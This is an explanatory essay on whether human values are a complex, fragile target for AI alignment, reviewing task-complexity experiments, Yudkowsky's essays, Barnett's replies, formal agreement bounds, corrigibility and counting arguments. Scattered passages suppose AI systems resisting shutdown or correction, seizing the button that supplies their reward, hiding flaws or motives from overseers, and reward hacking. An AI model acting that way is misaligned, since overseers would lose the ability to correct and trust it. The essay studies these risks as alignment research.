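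K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y), up to a small correction

A target that takes a long description to specify from scratch can take a short one given a model that already contains its parts. The model itself still takes a long description, but pretraining has already found it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) applies this idea to tasks. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on it, and its conditional complexity as the length of the shortest such program when the program can use a model's weights. Any program that works gives an upper limit on these lengths, so the researchers built programs from short prompts, compressed training examples or small corrections to the weights, and measured their lengths in bits.

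A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 545 characters of ordinary text, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The program is tiny compared with Olmo3-32B's weights, which take up about 500 billion bits at 16 bits per weight.

Even so, 4,358 bits is more than 30 times the 133 bits for the line from *Hamlet*, and blind guessing would not find that particular program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Many other programs may do equally well, which would make the target easier to hit than its shortest description suggests.

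The group also compared stages of training in a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo3. Their best result on GSM8K was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Part of the drop in program length may be due to the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training problems.

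For developers who start from a pretrained model, conditional complexity is a more relevant measure of difficulty than the algorithmic complexity that Rogero uses. Human values might need a very long description from scratch but only a short one given a model that has learned about them from text, though how much models have learned about them is a separate question.

It also matters whether further training brings out an existing ability or adds a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure that can help distinguish the two. The measure is the total number of bits needed to encode each training example before the model learns from it, minus the bits needed to encode the same examples with the finished model. This difference is the predictive information that the weights have absorbed. Adding a new ability requires the model to absorb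 more of this information than bringing out a latent one, which may take little data.

### From task scores to motives

A dense supply of good arithmetic solvers does not show that models with good motives are also dense. Density varies even among simple behaviours. Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search with 300 changes per model and found copies that did better on GSM8K for 12 of 18 models. They then tried nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a cipher. For each, they had measured how far they could scale or rotate the trained vector before the behaviour broke down. Random search found no improved copies for the quarter of cases that tolerated the least change, and found some in only 17% of the cases that tolerated the most.

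Motives are also harder to score than arithmetic. RandOpt keeps whatever raises the score, including better formatting and luck. Gan and Isola saw a similar effect when they selected altered copies of an image generator for making blue pictures. If developers selected copies by their answers to 200 questions about honesty, they might get honest models, or models that use the phrasing the test rewards. To measure the solution density of good motives, researchers would first need a test that models with bad motives reliably fail, and none of these experiments includes one.

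## Are human values a complicated target?

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have no short description. Rogero's argument depends on it, and the best-known example comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specify occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre.

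In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagines wishing for your mother to be out of a burning building. An explosion that throws her out would grant the wish. If you ruled out explosions, she might fall from a window and break her neck. You want her alive, unburned and not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

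Whether the pump produces an explosion depends on how strongly it optimises. An outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by the chance that the pump doesn't reset it. Suppose firefighters would rescue her one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her out one time in a million. The pump must then be more than 100,000 times as likely to keep the explosion as the rescue before the explosion becomes the more likely result. The example is therefore a warning about very strong optimisation of an incomplete goal.

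*Thou Art Godshatter*, which Yudkowsky wrote in the same month, offers an explanation of how a single criterion produced the many separate human values, or "a thousand shards of desire". Natural selection favours genes only for the copies they leave, but an animal can't work out that eating sugary food in autumn will help it have offspring the following summer. So evolved brains reward things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, status and friendship. Once humans could plan, they planned to get those things, and invented contraception.

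### What the thesis claims

The most exact version of the thesis is in *Complexity of value*, an entry on the reference site Arbital that Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2016. The thesis is true if developers have no reliable and acceptable way to write down, directly and briefly, preferences that would lead an AI to achieve enough of what is valuable.

One argument that human values are a complicated target is that they consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to want for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, peace and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could do nothing else, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

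The entry contrasts human values with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could therefore discover general relativity. If value has no such core, an AI that handles several kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a new kind.

Another part of the case is that no simple principle generates all these facts. The entry supports this by noting that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is below one in 10²³, since ten bytes are 80 bits. This is weak evidence, because nobody drew human values at random from all possible strings. A million digits of π look as patternless as a random string, but a short program can print them. The long record of failed attempts to find such a principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's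 reduction of all value to pleasure, is better evidence, though one that works may still be undiscovered.

The thesis covers only goals that someone specifies in full, without further reference to humans. Yudkowsky calls a solution "meta" if it adds a step of indirection, such as having the AI learn values from labelled examples. A short learning program could therefore lead to good values even if the thesis is true, because the data would supply the missing information. According to the entry, though, the data may leave out some distinctions.

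One commenter on the entry doubts that the degree of complexity matters much for policy. The commenter argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, nobody should be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular definition of diamond. The reply was that complexity still matters for modest requests, such as telling an AI to paint all cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars.

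### How long could the description be?

Values that people inherit have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each letter is one of four, so it takes about 6.2 billion bits to write down. Natural selection seems to preserve only around a tenth of those letters, and that tenth has to encode the whole body, so the part that shapes motives must be much smaller. The weights of Olmo3-32B, the language model from the experiments on task complexity, take up about 80 times as many bits as the entire genome.

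This bound is a conditional complexity because it takes for granted a cell to read the genome and a world for the person to grow up in. It also leaves out what people learn. Identical twins share a genome but can still disagree about religion or the treatment of animals. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, a person's values may be complicated because experience shapes them too.

Human memory also limits how complicated a person's values can be, since nobody can care about a distinction they can't represent. Someone who lives to 80 is awake for about 1.7 billion seconds. If they retained ten bits per second, which is probably generous, a lifetime of learning would add 17 billion bits to the genome's 6.2 billion. That total is a rough upper limit for one person's values, and it would also have to cover everything else they know, such as faces and irregular verbs. A description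 of everyone's values would also have to cover their disagreements.

People can care about things far more complicated than a brain, such as a rainforest, but they do so by referring to the forest, not by storing a description of every tree.

These upper limits hardly matter for random guessing, which would already be hopeless at 1,000 bits if only one description would do. They do matter for a system that learns from trillions of words, because a few billion bits may be manageable for it.

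### Do preferences vary along only a few dimensions?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that human values are learnable only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels.

The post relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning what someone wants by watching them act. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A learner then has enough demonstrations if their number m satisfies

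m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

Here ε is the error allowed, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the person plans. With an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that we are doomed if values have 1,000 dimensions, since 20 billion demonstrations are too many. With ten dimensions, the number would be about 200 times smaller. But the formula only gives a number that is certain to be enough. A learner might succeed with fewer demonstrations, so the formula can't show that high-dimensional values are unlearnable.

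As evidence that preferences have few dimensions, the post cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 550,000 comparisons in which a person or an AI system chose the better of two answers. A model turned each answer into a list of numbers (2,048 for the smaller model, Gemma-2B). The researchers subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. They then tested the top 100 directions, using each on its own to choose between new pairs of answers.

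The table compares the best of the 100 with a single direction that the researchers trained on the same data.

| Test (Gemma-2B) | Trained direction | Best of 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, overall | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% |

The direction with the most variation was also the best overall, and most of the other good ones were among the first 40. Luck explains little of the high scores, because the best of a hundred directions performing at chance would typically score about 64% on a test of 80 questions, far below 96%.

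However, Luo and colleagues took the lists of numbers from a version of Gemma-2B already trained to predict preferences, and that training may have created the dominant direction. The comparisons are also between chatbot answers, which involve only a small part of what people value. The forum post quotes a similar result from *Alignment is Localized*, where four components that accounted for about 15% of the total variance reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training.

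A reader of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* raised a more basic objection. A language model may have a single direction that stands for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains what the model knows about elephants. Similarly, a single direction for "good" may show how the model ranks things without containing its idea of goodness. Another reader replied that the model's whole idea of goodness must still fit inside its weights. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each has 64 billion bits, and most of them must encode other things.

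### Barnett and Yudkowsky

If a model's weights already contain a good description of human values, developers may not need to supply one. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. In response, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now consider alignment easier than they had before.

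Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values, specifying them, and caring about them. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, developers need something they can consult that judges outcomes about as well as a person does. An AI that cares about human values acts on them. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values and never thought that understanding them would make it care about them.

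The dispute is mostly about specification, which MIRI had long described as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared the problem to the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4, however, usually did what people meant, not just what they literally said. Barnett concludes that complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values, because nobody can write them all down.

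In a note added to the wishes essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay had always been about how much has to get into what the AI wants, not what it could predict or understand. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that even a perfect judge of outcomes would not reduce that amount. Barnett answered that it would, because developers could then make the AI care about the judge's verdict, which is a much simpler goal. Yudkowsky objected that the judge has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expects supervisors to keep control, partly because checking work tends to be easier than doing it.

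They may also mean different things by "human values". If the term means the judgements that ordinary people make, a language model can report them fairly well. If it means what people would want after long, careful reflection, matching an average person is not enough. Barnett points out that the wishes essay refers to the judgements "you would make", which sounds like ordinary judgements.

Barnett is right that the difficulty of telling a machine what we want has largely gone. The Outcome Pump failed because its owner had to describe a rescue in terms of distance, whereas a present-day model would interpret "get her out safely" correctly. This doesn't settle whether a more capable AI would make that its goal.

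### Knowing a value and acting on it

Humans can understand the criterion that shaped their desires without adopting it as a goal. Biologists, for example, know what natural selection favours, but this knowledge has not led them to give up contraception.

Knowing and caring are harder to separate in a language model. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay points out that a model's predictions become actions as soon as its text controls something. A model that behaves well when given a simple instruction already cares about values in that practical sense. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, admits that GPT-4 might be hiding other motives, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour is genuine. Barnett adds that this doesn't prove smarter AIs will be easy to align. A model that wanted only approval would also give good answers to people who were checking, so good answers alone are limited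 evidence about motives.

If a model already represents the right concept, training only has to connect that concept to the model's choices. This takes just enough information to pick out the concept from what is already there. Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits. In Gemma-2B, naming one of the 2,048 directions and which way along it is better takes 12 bits, while specifying an arbitrary direction at 16 bits per number takes about 33,000. The instruction "Do what a kind and sensible person would approve of" takes about 400 bits as plain text. All of these are tiny compared with the billions of bits in a genome.

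But a short pointer helps only if the training process can use it. Another contributor to the debate imagined a biologist who wants to grow meat in vats and needs cells with 500 particular gene variants. A program that scores genomes gives programmers a short description of the target, but it doesn't help a biologist who can't put those variants into a cell. Likewise, a short phrase for "good" doesn't give developers a way to make an AI pursue what is good.

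The analogy is too pessimistic about behaviour. Developers can already change what a model does by training very few parameters. TinyLoRA, for example, trained only 13 for school mathematics. It is unknown whether such small changes can affect a model's motives as reliably as its skills.

A pointer also has to pick out the right concept among similar ones. "What is good" and "what people call good" agree in most cases, and a training set may not contain the cases where they differ.

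### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) formally analyzes how the difficulty of alignment grows. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, have M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely, exchange messages, and update their beliefs rationally. They are aligned when their expected scores for every objective differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

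If D is the number of states in the largest task, the agents can always reach agreement within a number of messages proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

For one human, one AI and one objective, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). D can be enormous, since a situation described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible states. But the formula is an upper limit, so some problems may need far fewer messages.

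Nayebi also derives a lower limit. For some objectives, the agents must exchange a number of bits proportional to at least

MN² log(1/ε)

The proof uses a case in which each agent holds a private number and all of them must estimate the total. Every pair must exchange about log(1/ε) bits, and Nayebi adds these up over all pairs. This sum seems to overstate how communication grows with the number of agents, N, because one message can serve many pairs. The agents could pass a running total down a line and then announce the result, which takes only about N log(N/ε) bits. The growth with the number of tasks, M, is better supported because every task in the example has its own private numbers. Overlapping objectives could require less communication.

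With two agents, 1,000 objectives and an error of 1%, the lower limit is about 27,000 bits, up to a constant factor, which is not very daunting in itself. In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work, one commenter notes that pretraining doesn't avoid this requirement, since building a pointer takes the same information. The person replying accepts this but points out that 30 trillion tokens of text carry about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

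Nayebi's upper limit is far higher for agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, where it grows exponentially. In one example with one human and one AI, the limit exceeds 10 to the power of 26 billion steps, even though the task has only one possible state and both sides would know its score immediately. The limit is therefore too loose in this example to indicate how long alignment would take.

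Nayebi's agents are sincere and want to agree, so the result concerns how much communication it takes to convey values. An AI with other motives would be a further problem. Nayebi also notes that the agents need to communicate less if they start with the same beliefs, and that training on human text may bring an AI's beliefs close to ours. If the agents share beliefs and have unlimited computing power, the number of messages no longer depends on D.

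In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) adds that reward hacking (scoring well in ways nobody intended) is inevitable when there are many states and limited samples, because rare but very bad states get too little coverage. The paper recommends focusing oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

### Obedience and corrigibility

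If agreement on everything is too hard to achieve, developers could aim for something smaller, such as obedience. Literal obedience is no use, since the Outcome Pump is perfectly obedient. A useful servant also has to avoid doing what its owner would object to. A reader of the wishes essay argues that this requires only common sense about ordinary limits, not a complete morality, and language models now have much of that common sense. Yudkowsky answers in the essay that people can't predict which of their values a plan will affect, especially when they ask for something larger or longer-lasting than a rescue.

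Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, is a simpler target than human values. The off-switch game, which Nayebi treats as a special case of the agreement framework, shows one way it could arise. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human will allow the plan only if it is good, so the robot has a reason not to disable the switch.

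This depends on the robot caring about what the human wants, being unsure what that is, and trusting the human to choose well. It gains nothing by waiting once it becomes certain, and if it wants something else, the human's decision is only an obstacle. Yudkowsky has argued on similar grounds that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since an AI with almost any goal can better achieve it by avoiding correction. Even a pause button needs a careful specification, because an AI could comply with every press while making sure that nobody wants to press it.

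Corrigibility may still have a much shorter description than human values. That wouldn't make it common among possible goals, just as "all tails" is easy to describe but rare among long sequences of coin flips. Corrigibility is attractive mainly because developers could correct mistakes in an AI's other values later. According to Arbital, this works only if accepting correction is one of the AI's preferences, so developers would have to get at least that preference right from the start.

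## How much is lost by a near miss?

Even if developers had to get only one preference right, such as an AI's willingness to accept correction, they would still need to know how precise they had to be. Fragility of value is the thesis that a slightly wrong description of what humans value loses most of the value. It differs from complexity of value, which concerns only the length of the right description. A photograph of a forest takes millions of bits to describe, but viewers would still see the forest if someone changed one pixel in a hundred. A password is far shorter, but it becomes useless if one character is wrong.

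The size of a target depends on how fast value falls with distance from the ideal. Suppose an AI's goals can differ from ideal ones along ten independent dimensions, and success means keeping at least half of the possible value. If value falls with distance d as 1 − d, any point within 0.5 of the ideal succeeds. If it falls as e^(−10d), a point must be within about 0.07. The first target is 7.2 times as wide, so in ten dimensions its volume is about 380 million times as large. Finding it among random points takes about 28.5 fewer bits of selection.

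### A future without boredom

The thesis takes its name from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. Human morality here includes the standards people use to revise their moral views.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and friendship but not care whether the discoveries and friends were real, and spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend who did not exist. A third might care about everything except conscious experience and make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this third mind is possible.

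Trying new things helps an intelligent mind find the best option, but becomes less useful once it has found it. Someone who will eat out 1,000 times in a town with 20 restaurants, and who cares only about the quality of each meal, should try each place a few times and then go to the best one every night. Humans want variety even when they know which option is best. Yudkowsky regards this desire as a quirk of human evolution that most possible minds would lack. A standard example of a mind without it is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible.

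The thesis allows for futures that would seem very strange to us, and Yudkowsky says that leaving out a value would ruin everything only for some values. The examples make it plausible that there are several such values. But each example removes a value completely, so the examples don't show what would happen if an AI had every human value but got some of them slightly wrong.

### Adding and multiplying

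Suppose the value of a future depends on ten factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. If the factors contribute separately, the total value is the average of the scores, so a future that scores 0.8 on every factor has 80% of the maximum value. If each factor scales the effect of all the others, the total is the product of the scores, and the same future has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the maximum.

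The table adds a third rule, the tenth root of the product, which is also known as the geometric mean.

| Scores of the ten factors | Average | Product | Tenth root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 98% right | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| All 80% right | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine perfect, one half right | 95% | 50% | 93% |
| Nine perfect, one missing | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Under the third rule, a missing factor destroys everything, but small errors in all ten factors do little harm. So Yudkowsky could be right about boredom even if small errors are mostly harmless.

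It is hard to say which rule is correct, partly because nobody has a scale for being "80% right" about friendship. Replacing every score with its tenth root turns the second rule into the third, so the 11% depends on both how we score the factors and how they combine.

### *No Easy Eutopia*

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025) applies the multiplicative model to the long-term future. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote it for *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between extinction and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 50% if it is exactly as good as that gamble at even odds, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 50%.

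Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to picture a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, without war or environmental destruction. They argue that even this could miss most of the possible value. If additional happy lives make the world better, a society confined to one solar system would leave nearly all the available space unused. People might own conscious software, or give it so many votes that it displaced human values. A future full of blissful minds with no knowledge or friendships would be wonderful if only experience matters, but close to worthless if other things matter too. For most of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

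A simple model scores each future by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. A future counts as mostly great if it scores at least half the 99.99th percentile, and only about 0.6% do. If the five factors were averaged instead of multiplied, about 62% of futures would reach half of the new 99.99th percentile.

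The result also depends on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average score would be 1/6, more than five times as high, even though each factor's average would be the same. Good reasoning might have this effect by helping a society get many of these choices right.

On some of the moral views that Moorhouse and MacAskill examine, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

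Other views set an upper limit on value, which a modest utopia might nearly reach. Some of these count good and bad things separately, with the same limit for each. If a happy society around one star gets halfway to the limit for good, one star's worth of misery gets halfway to the limit for bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could be perfect around all but one of them and still lose half its value.

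Less is lost by a near miss on views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But these views imply that if good and bad were exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would raise the total from no better than extinction to mostly great. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, one reader proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, so that one more solar system would hardly matter. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but objected that it would probably make early extinction look desirable, because it would limit how much good futures count, but not very bad ones.

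Carl Shulman raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. If value is the product of very many factors, improving a few of them achieves little. With 100 factors, each at half its maximum, perfecting ten multiplies the value by about 1,000 but leaves it below 10⁻²⁷ of the maximum. Shulman concluded that the futures most worth protecting are those in which people get things right systematically. MacAskill replied that the objection holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five.

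A near-best future is a narrow target only if the standard for "near-best" is demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. By their measure, anyone who keeps that preference values the utopia at more than 10% of the best future. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, but their arguments rest on disputed moral theories. Even a future that achieves a millionth of the possible value could be far better than the present.

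### What happens to values that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens when an objective leaves something out. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on that objective.

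One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, at which point all four equal 5. If it continues until variety and wellbeing reach zero, the total drops to 14.1.

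As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can do better on its objective by lowering that attribute and spending the freed resources on something the objective includes. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

How bad this is depends on how low the minimum lies. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, which share a fixed budget so that a + b = 0. The person's utility is

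U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b)

so a shortage of either attribute hurts more as it gets worse. The robot's objective mentions only a.

| a (in the objective) | b (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −148 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,000 |

The robot helps at first, but then does more and more damage. The damage stops at −148 if b can't go below −5, but has no limit if b has no minimum.

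The general theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, utility ends up at or below u, whichever incomplete objective the person chose and however the robot pursues it.

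To prove this, consider the state that scores best on the robot's objective among those with a utility of at least u. From there, the robot can still raise its score if it slightly lowers an attribute that its objective omits. The highest-scoring states must therefore have a utility below u.

The theorem applies only to objectives that omit some attributes entirely, not to those that include every attribute with slightly wrong weights. In the two-attribute example, suppose the robot's objective gives b half its proper weight. The robot then stops at a = 0.35, where the utility is −2.12, close to the best possible value of −2. An AI that slightly undervalues something can therefore be nearly harmless even when it optimises as hard as it can. But if b gets a hundredth of its proper weight, the utility ends at −10.1, worse than at the start.

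### Limited impact and revisable objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two ways to avoid the loss. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If its objective also weighs the other attributes correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The other way is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. This isn't enough if the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The only guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off at once. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot never wastes resources, and its objective contains the attributes for which extra resources currently do the most good, then small enough improvements in its score always help the person. The person can then update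 the objective as circumstances change.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the updates. By combining updates with limits on the robot's impact, the person can reach the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shape of utility and resources.

### Extremal Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* explains extremal Goodhart, the version that concerns extreme optimisation. A slightly wrong objective may agree well with true value across familiar cases, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the two may no longer agree. If so, a high score is no longer evidence of true value, and we should expect the highest-scoring outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

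The recommendation system's score and the true total rise together until all four attributes reach 5, so a designer who had seen only that range might think the objective was a good one. The objective fails for a more specific reason than in Carlsmith's account. The omitted attributes compete with the included ones for resources, so optimisation pushes them down, which can be worse than leaving them to chance.

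Carlsmith notes that extremal Goodhart doesn't prove that an objective has to be exactly right. A proof would have to show when and why a slightly wrong objective stops agreeing with the right one.

### Differences between people

People also have different values, and Carlsmith asks whether the argument counts against them too. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or one in which people lived in simulations of a perfect life. According to Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, such futures are almost worthless, and in that sense these friends are no better than paperclip maximisers.

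Similar values can also lead to very different outcomes when taken to extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If every small difference in values were disastrous, nobody could safely trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after their values had changed a little.

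Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky. He expects a great many people would produce a future much better than one full of paperclips. If that is right, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimisation.

Defenders of fragility can answer that humans share genes, a brain design and much of their culture, so they might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith considers this a convenient empirical assumption that nobody has yet defended. Defenders can also point out that only some values are critical, and people may differ mostly about the others. But Carlsmith's friends disagree with Yudkowsky about boredom and contact with reality, two of the values that *Value is Fragile* treats as critical.

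### Learned values and gradual correction

Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that the usual examples involve very particular kinds of error. Leaving consciousness out of a description of value is like leaving nostrils out of a description of a face. Someone writing the description by hand might make that mistake, but a system that learned from thousands of photographs probably wouldn't. Its idea of a face would be imperfect in less damaging ways, and Grace expects the same of values that an AI learns from examples.

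Defenders reply that an error that looks small inside a network may not look small to people. One reader suggested testing this by finding the image that a classifier rates as most like a cat and checking whether people see a cat. A simple search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network tends to produce meaningless noise. The network may recognise ordinary cats well, but the search goes far beyond ordinary pictures, as in extremal Goodhart.

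This is a good reason not to let an AI maximise a learned score without limit, but it is weaker evidence against systems that imitate good examples. Image generators produce convincing faces because they are trained to produce images like those in their training data, not the most face-like image possible. Another participant in the debate adds that an AI could keep learning about human values as it became more capable, instead of pursuing a fixed early version of them.

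Grace's other doubt is about how long the flaws would last. A flawed AI that suddenly took over the world might keep its flaws forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify or replace them, and the outcome depends on whether people can repair the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose flawed systems cost society 1% of its potential value each month, and people repair a fifth of the accumulated damage each month. The loss then levels off at about 5%. If people lose the ability to make repairs, the loss keeps growing. Grace notes that laws and social pressure already restrain many corporations and political processes whose aims differ from what people broadly want.

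Defenders answer that these checks work because no existing organisation is much more powerful than all the others combined, but an AI might become that powerful. An AI might also hide its flaws to avoid correction, and training would then do nothing to keep its hidden goals close to the intended ones. Grace's proposal is still compatible with *Value is Fragile*. If people keep the power to correct AI systems, their own values continue to shape the future, which Yudkowsky says a good future requires.

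## Does a small target make a miss likely?

Even if good values are a small and fragile target, it doesn't follow that training will miss them. That conclusion needs a counting argument, an inference from "most possibilities have property X" to "the actual outcome will probably have X". For the goals of an AI, it runs as follows:

1. Many different goals would lead an AI to perform well in training.
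2. Only a small share of those goals would lead it to treat people well once it was powerful.
3. Training is about as likely to produce any one of these goals as any other.
4. Training will therefore probably produce an AI that treats people badly.

The third premise is a claim about how training works, and many versions of the argument leave it out. To see how much depends on it, suppose we could list all the goals that fit the training data and sort them into good and bad. Then

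P(good) / P(bad) = (number of good goals / number of bad goals) × (average chance of each good goal / average chance of each bad goal)

The third premise sets the second fraction to 1. If one goal in a million is good, training then has a one in a million chance of success. But if training makes a typical good goal ten million times as likely as a typical bad one, it succeeds about 91% of the time.

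### From mind design space to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2008 Yudkowsky described a "mind design space" that contains every possible mind, with all of humanity in one tiny dot. Designs of up to a trillion bits allow for about 2 to the power of a trillion minds. Yudkowsky argued that a claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But these chances are not independent. For example, no mind can name the largest prime number, because no largest prime exists.

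Yudkowsky's 2008 essay argues from numbers alone. He warned readers only against generalising about all possible minds, and did not infer that developers would probably build a bad mind.

Later texts go further. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes a 2013 summary in which Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The statement is plausible, but developers do not generate goals at random, so applying it to the goals they produce requires a further premise.

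In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that the choice of a utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom" and that training does little to narrow it. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it does not correct a bad goal that produces good behaviour on every training example. Yudkowsky also argues that developers have no general method for putting a particular motive into a system or for checking that it is there.

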